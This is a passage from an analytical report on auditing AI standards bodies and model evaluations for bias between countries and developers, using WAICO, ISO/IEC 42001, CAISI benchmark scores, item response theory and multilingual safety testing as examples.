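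KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that China presents WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. The many African and Asian signatories give this some support on the development dimension. Coherence is more doubtful, since ISO, IEC and ITU already write AI standards. China says it welcomes more members, but the tuna case shows why an auditor should ask whether outsiders have a right to join or need the existing members' consent.

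At least one phrase in its text can be traced. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), the organisation upholds a vision of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". Xinhua reported that in November a ministry spokesman used the same phrase, in Chinese, to describe China's own approach to getting the organisation running. This suggests that the sponsor influenced the drafting, as one would expect. But the phrase gives China no power over anyone, so it would be much more useful to trace the clauses on money and membership.

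Role reversal, which here means imagining that the United States had proposed WAICO, gives a mixed result. China has belonged to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund since 1980, although both are based in Washington and give the United States the most votes, so it could hardly object to an American proposal with one vote per member. But it might well object if three American allies could bring such a treaty into force and set everyone's contributions before China had ratified it.

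For ISO/IEC 42001, the answer depends on which roles the auditor reverses. Microsoft could probably accept the same text if its editor worked at Huawei, because the requirements to assess risks and keep records do not depend on a particular company's technology. Roberts and Ziosi cite the American developer Anthropic and the Indian company Infosys as evidence that the standard is coming into use. But if a hospital's managers imagined themselves as its patients, they might not accept that the hospital should choose which risks count. The European Commission objected to the standard on similar grounds.

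| Method and sense of neutrality | ISO/IEC 42001 | WAICO's founding agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedure** (procedural) | One vote per country, but uneven participation. *Missing:* public record of how the committee answered comments | One vote per member and no Chinese veto, but early ratifiers can set the first rules. *Missing:* record of how the signatories negotiated |
| **People and money** (aim) | A Microsoft employee edited it. *Missing:* full list of drafters and their employers | China proposed it and hosts the Secretariat. *Missing:* budget, donors and staff |
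| **Text** (procedural and aim) | Comparison with EN 18286 is possible. *Missing:* drafts and submissions | Contains a Chinese diplomatic formula. *Missing:* drafts and proposed changes |
| **Costs and gains** (effect) | Fixed costs probably weigh most on small firms. *Missing:* data on adopters, costs and sales | Chinese suppliers are well placed to benefit. *Missing:* all results, since work has barely begun |
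| **Role reversal** (justification) | Rival companies could accept it, but people exposed to the risks might not. *Missing:* systematic evidence of their views | Voting rules probably pass, but the low threshold for starting may not. *Missing:* China's response to a comparable American offer |

The gaps in the table show what information to ask for. A government thinking of joining WAICO could request the draft financial rules before it ratifies, when it still has some bargaining power. The gaps don't count in either sponsor's favour, but they aren't evidence of bias either, because ISO and IEC keep comments private for all their standards and a new organisation has no accounts to publish.

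Adding up the rows into a single neutrality score would be a mistake. Good voting rules don't make up for a cost that a small firm can't afford, and the score wouldn't show whether an instrument's problem was its voting rules or its cost.

### The auditor's own values

Every audit depends on choices that others could dispute. The six WTO principles come from trade officials, who care about open markets and developing countries' access to them. The principles cover the rights of a patient or a job applicant much less. The United States Studies Centre's comparison with innovation output also reflects a view about who ought to lead, since under it a country with few inventions has a weaker claim to a post.

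Suppose a country holds 10% of the leadership posts in a standards body with 50 members, and has 18% of the world's people and 10% of its patents. The country has too few posts for its population, the right number for its patents, and five times its share if every member should hold an equal 2%. An auditor who reports only that the country is "over-represented" has made an undisclosed political judgment about which comparison to use.

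Every auditor needs a standard of comparison and can state which one they used. A critic who knows that the auditor used patents can redo the calculation with population, and each side then has to give reasons for allocating posts by one or the other. If the auditor hides the comparison, the critic can only accuse the auditor of bias.

This reply is partly convincing. Disclosing the comparison lets others dispute the audit but doesn't make it neutral, because an auditor could still choose the comparison that produces the preferred answer. Choosing the comparisons before seeing the data and reporting the result under several of them would make this harder. Using auditors from countries with different interests would also help. The centre notes that the EU, the United States and Australia all say they want standards to reflect their values, so an auditor from any of them might overlook a value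 that seems obvious to them.

### What a sponsor's interest can prove

Almost everyone who makes an instrument has an interest in it, so an auditor who finds such an interest learns very little about whether the instrument is biased. Suppose that 40 of 100 instruments are biased, and that sponsors have an interest in all 40 of those and in 54 of the other 60. An auditor who finds an interest can rule out only the six instruments without one, so the chance that the instrument is biased rises from 40% to 40/94, or about 43%.

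Better evidence appears much more often in biased cases than in unbiased ones. Suppose committees accept the sponsor's wording over technical objections, without recording a reason, in 24 of the 40 biased cases but only six of the 60 unbiased ones. If the auditor finds that this happened, the chance of bias is 24/30, or 80%. An interest is a good reason to look for such evidence, but it doesn't adequately replace it.

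Excluding everyone with an interest wouldn't help either, because a committee needs their expertise, as the European Commission argued about JTC 21. Even people in standards bodies who sell nothing have an interest, since their institutions need standards to write. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that to some of them "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

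Even if a standard has a proven bias towards Arden, a government in Belmont's position can sensibly adopt it, as long as no better one is available and the government isn't giving up the chance to negotiate for one.

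## How to test an evaluation for bias between developers or countries

An audit of a standard relies mostly on documents. An evaluation also produces scores, which an auditor can check for signs that models from one developer or country score lower than equally capable models from others.

### Does the test measure what its title claims?

If a reasoning test requires answers in a strict format, a developer that has trained its models heavily on that format will gain marks for formatting, which readers will mistake for better reasoning. This weakens the test's *construct validity*, the degree to which its scores support claims about what it is supposed to measure.

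Many published benchmarks have weak evidence of it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Their 29 expert reviewers found a weakness in almost every article:

- 78% defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured it.
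- 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 12% took their tasks only from data that was readily available.

The percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately. In one of their examples, students sit an exam without a calculator, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam may not predict how it handles larger numbers. CAISI's mathematics results have a similar limit. According to its benchmark descriptions, they come from 143 advanced high-school problems, so they are better evidence of a model's ability in competition maths than in an engineer's calculations.

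Auditors can also compare a benchmark's model rankings with those from other tests. Two tests of bias should rank models similarly, and their rankings should match those from a test of reasoning less closely. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them. Tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy rankings on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, matched those from tests of reasoning more closely than those from other tests of bias. A developer could therefore look less biased because its models reason well. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

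### When a question is harder for one group

Item response theory lets an auditor examine individual questions. Its usual formula is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where

- P is the chance that a model answers the question correctly
- θ (theta) is the model's ability
- b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability
- a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones
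- exp is the exponential function

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. CAISI uses a simpler version in which a is 1 for every question.

*Differential item functioning* means that a question is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. Suppose models from Arden and Belmont all have an ability of 0, and a is 1. If a question has a difficulty of 0 for Arden's models, their chance of success is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If its difficulty is 0.5 for Belmont's models, their chance is 1/(1 + exp(0.5)), or about 38%.

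On CAISI's scale, where a 400-point difference means ten times the odds of solving a task, a shift of 0.5 equals about 87 points. If every question were that much harder for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the bias would account for less than half of the 199-point gap between it and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

But this method can't detect a bias that affects every question equally. If every question is 0.5 harder for a model, its results are the same as if its ability were 0.5 lower. Analysts therefore need *anchors*, questions they have reason to think are equally hard for both groups. They then look for other questions that are harder for one group relative to the anchors. If the anchors also favour Arden, the analysis will miss that part of the bias.

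### Unfair questions and real differences in skill

A question may be harder for Belmont's models because Belmont's developers neglected the skill it tests. CAISI's overall scores imply that Opus 4.6 should beat DeepSeek's V4 Pro in every field, yet V4 Pro did better on all three maths tests. An analyst would probably flag many maths questions as unexpectedly easy for V4 Pro and many hacking tasks as unexpectedly hard. Both patterns could simply reflect what DeepSeek trained it to do.

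School examiners have the same difficulty. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) analysed 42,180 English and maths questions for pupils in grades 3 to 11 to find words associated with differences between groups. Many of the words belonged to minor topics that the examiners had included on purpose. Removing those questions would have narrowed the test without making it fairer.

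Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read each flagged question. If Belmont's models fail a programming task because they can't find the error, the task is fair. If they fail because the task assumes they know an American tax form, the testers should rewrite it.

A test with few models per country has little statistical power. An analyst would need about 250 models from each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 38% on one question, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. CAISI used 35 models in total for its May 2026 estimate. Running each model many times gives a better estimate for that model but not for its country, and models from one developer tend to resemble each other. Testing many questions also makes false alarms likely. CAISI's hacking benchmark has 285 tasks, so about 14 would look biased at the 5% level even if none were.

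Analysts can get stronger evidence by pooling similar questions. If four models from each country attempt 100 questions of the same type, each country has 400 attempts, and a 12-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. This would be good evidence about those eight models but weak evidence about the two countries. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, described systematic work of this kind across model families as "still nascent".

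### Does the ranking survive different choices?

In a sensitivity analysis, the auditor changes one choice at a time, such as the tests, their weights or the comparison models, and checks whether the ranking changes. This requires no extra models. NIST published enough of V4 Pro's scores for anyone to run a simple version.

The table averages percentages, weighting each included field equally unless stated otherwise. This is cruder than CAISI's own method, which adjusts for the difficulty of each question and includes older benchmarks. Some leads differ by 0.1 from the difference between the scores shown because of rounding.

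| Tests included | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 63.1 | 70.7 | 7.7 |
| Without the hacking test | 70.8 | 76.9 | 6.1 |
| Without SWE-Bench Verified | 60.1 | 68.8 | 8.8 |
| Without PortBench | 66.1 | 72.6 | 6.6 |
| Without ARC-AGI-2 | 67.3 | 72.7 | 5.3 |
| All nine, with equal weight for each test | 72.1 | 76.9 | 4.8 |
| Seven public tests | 71.1 | 75.0 | 4.0 |
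| Two non-public tests | 45.0 | 61.5 | 16.5 |
| Public tests without hacking | 84.1 | 84.7 | 0.6 |

Opus 4.6 leads in every row. It also stays 7.4 to 8.0 points ahead if any one science or maths test is dropped. V4 Pro would catch up only if science and maths together made up about 90% of the weight, so the ranking doesn't depend on CAISI's decision to weight the five fields equally.

The size of the lead is much less certain. It falls by about half if the auditor excludes the non-public tests, and almost disappears if the auditor also excludes the hacking test, where V4 Pro's score is only an estimate. Averaging percentages also understates differences near the top of the scale. For example, a model that scores 92% fails more than twice as often as one that scores 97%. If the auditor compares odds instead, Opus 4.6 still leads across all nine tests, but the two models are nearly level on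 the public ones.

The choice of comparison model matters even more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averages 83.1, 20 points above V4 Pro. But V4 Pro beats the smaller GPT-5.4 mini by 67.3 to 65.3 on the four fields where both have scores.

The same problem affects tests of political behaviour. For *Hawkish AI?*, the Washington think tank CSIS gave DeepSeek-V3 more than 400 international crisis scenarios. The model recommended significantly more aggressive responses than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, but its responses resembled those of Google's Gemini and a small Llama model from Meta. A tester who compared it only with GPT-4o and Claude might have attributed the tendency to the model's Chinese origin. CSIS published the wider comparison, although the paper's subtitle mentions only DeepSeek's biases.

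### Two explanations for the gap on secret tests

Opus 4.6's lead over V4 Pro is about four times as large on the non-public tests as on the public ones. This may be because DeepSeek's training data contained answers to the public questions, which raised V4 Pro's public scores above its real ability. In that case, the non-public tests measure its ability more accurately.

The other explanation is task selection. PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 test different skills from most of the public benchmarks, so the gap might be just as large if their questions were public. CAISI designed PortBench itself and already knew from its 2025 evaluations that Chinese models lagged in software engineering. CAISI says it did not select tests by their results, which rules out choosing them after seeing V4 Pro's scores, but it could still have chosen them expecting Chinese models to do worse. DeepSeek also chose the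 benchmarks on which V4 Pro looked level with the best American models, so its selection could be slanted in V4 Pro's favor.

The American models' scores give a useful clue. This table compares their results on CAISI's public and secret software tests.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (secret) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 |
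| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 |

GPT-5.4 mini and V4 Pro did equally badly on PortBench relative to their public scores. OpenAI could also have trained on public answers, but a simpler explanation is that PortBench is especially hard for less capable models. Such training may still have contributed to V4 Pro's result, but the software scores can be explained without it.

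Testers could separate the two explanations by writing new secret questions to the same specification as a public set. Suppose V4 Pro scored 74% on the public questions and 64% on the new ones, while Opus 4.6 scored 79% and 78%. Both sets would test the same skill, so V4 Pro's extra nine-point drop would suggest that it had learned some of the public answers. If both models had instead dropped by ten points, the new questions would probably just be harder.

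### What the joint testing exercises found about language

A comparison that is fair in English may be unfair in another language. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the three joint testing exercises that the international network of AI safety and security institutes has published. The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first, a pilot in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, included a large multilingual test. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, and the United States did not take part.

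For the multilingual test, Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. People from the institutes then judged whether each answer was safe and relevant.

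*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%, without saying which was which. Safety was usually slightly worse outside English, but English was worse than some other languages on privacy. The difference between the two models reached 31 percentage points in some categories in Kiswahili, compared with about 11 on average. The choice of language can therefore change how far apart two developers appear.

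The institutes also compared human graders with an AI model acting as a judge. The two disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. The AI judge often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. Suppose a model gives 20 harmful answers for every 100 prompts in both English and Telugu, and the judge catches 19 in English but only 15 in Telugu. The model will look safer in Telugu even though it is equally harmful in both languages.

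Cultural context affected the results too. Canadian graders judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that Hong Kong immigrants face in Canada, although the translators had written the prompts for Hong Kong. Some prompts no longer tested harmful behaviour under Canadian law. Models also tended to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where graders considered them impolite, so a grader who looked only for explicit refusals could undercount safe answers.

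These findings are useful for method but provide limited evidence about the models, because the institutes used a single run per language and most languages had few graders.

The third exercise tested agents in nine languages, adding Hindi and dropping Cantonese and Malay. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cyberattacks. Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two models acting as agents and two others as judges.

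Adan and colleagues point out that the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. This is unsurprising, since one of the judges officially supported only English. Kenya contributed tasks and Kiswahili expertise, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the exercises. Canada doesn't appear to have run one either, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. Letting Kenya run its own tasks and choose a judge that worked in Kiswahili would have been a better check on the scoring.

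### Translated questions

Translation can change a question's difficulty even when the answer stays the same. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models the same questions in up to 11 languages. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, they found significant shifts in difficulty for about 48% of the questions they tested from a maths benchmark and 32% of those from a general-knowledge one.

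The order of difficulty of the maths benchmark's questions was fairly similar between German and Russian, with a correlation of 0.72, but very different between French and Telugu, at 0.19. In the general-knowledge test, the order of difficulty was more consistent across languages for science questions than for questions on subjects such as business and the humanities. An auditor who compares countries' models across languages should therefore check each translated question, especially outside science.

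A model can also be less safe in some languages than in others. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of a small Llama model on 75 harmful prompts. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were unsafe. Another AI model translated the prompts and a third classified the answers, so their mistakes may explain some of the difference. Even so, a developer that published only the English result would give Swahili and Bengali speakers a poor idea of the model's safety.

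### Plans published in advance

A tester who can choose among three weightings, four comparison models and whether to include each of two tests has 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 possible headline results. Publishing a plan before the tests begin prevents the tester from choosing the result that looks best. The plan should specify the tests, weights, comparison models and number of runs, and what happens if a run fails. Testers can keep the questions secret but publish a digital fingerprint of the question file, so outsiders can later check that nobody changed it.

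CAISI says it did part of this for V4 Pro, but NIST's account doesn't include a dated plan that outsiders could compare with the report. Publishing a plan in advance also wouldn't fix a biased set of tests, though it would let critics object before they knew the results.

### Graders who do not know the developer

Graders may judge a foreign model more harshly if they know who made it. This matters little for programming tasks, where a computer checks whether the code works, but a great deal for political answers or borderline advice.

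Chatbot Arena has used anonymous comparisons on a large scale, although an answer may reveal who made the model. The institutes have made less use of blinding. After the multilingual exercise, Vij and colleagues recommended blind testing, along with more varied graders and cross-checks. In the agent exercise, human graders could see the AI judges' verdicts, which may have swayed them towards agreeing and made the AI judges look more reliable than they were.

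Testers can measure this kind of bias directly by putting random developer names on the same answers. If graders call an answer harmful more often when it carries a Chinese company's name, the name has influenced them.

### Replication by a rival's institute

Allies have checked each other's work, but American and Chinese government institutes apparently haven't. The UK AI Security Institute tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own hacking tasks. Its estimate of how far leading open-weight models lag on narrow tasks is consistent with CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2. This is moderately reassuring because the two institutes used different tests, but it might not persuade a Chinese sceptic, since Britain and the United States are allies.

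Within the network, Japan and Australia also repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with slightly different computing arrangements. Repeating a test this way can reveal technical mistakes, but any bias in the choice of questions remains.

A Chinese institute could already download V4 Pro and run CAISI's public tests on it. To repeat the whole comparison, it would also need PortBench from CAISI and access to American models with their system-level safeguards off, and it seems unlikely to get either soon. CAISI and the Chinese institute could instead each write half of a new test and run all the tasks on models that both can use.

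| Tasks solved | American model | Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks written by the American institute | 70 | 55 |
| 100 tasks written by the Chinese institute | 62 | 66 |
| All 200 | 132 | 121 |

In these invented results, the American model leads overall, but the order reverses in the second row, which would show that the choice of tasks affected the ranking. The institutes should publish both rows as well as the total. They could begin with tests of mathematics or false answers, since neither government is likely to share its hardest hacking tasks.

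### Test sets held by a third party

An outside organisation can keep the questions away from both the tester and the developers. CAISI has tried this for one of its nine tests, ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation. But CAISI combined the scores differently from the foundation's official method. A third party that only holds the questions therefore leaves important decisions to the tester, so it would be better for the third party to run and score the test as well.

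Both sides would have to trust the holder, and funding from one developer could cause the same problems Epoch AI had with FrontierMath. Singapore might be acceptable to Washington and Beijing for technical subjects, since it has good relations with both and experience from the joint exercises. To be credible, it would need to disclose its funding and give both governments the same access.
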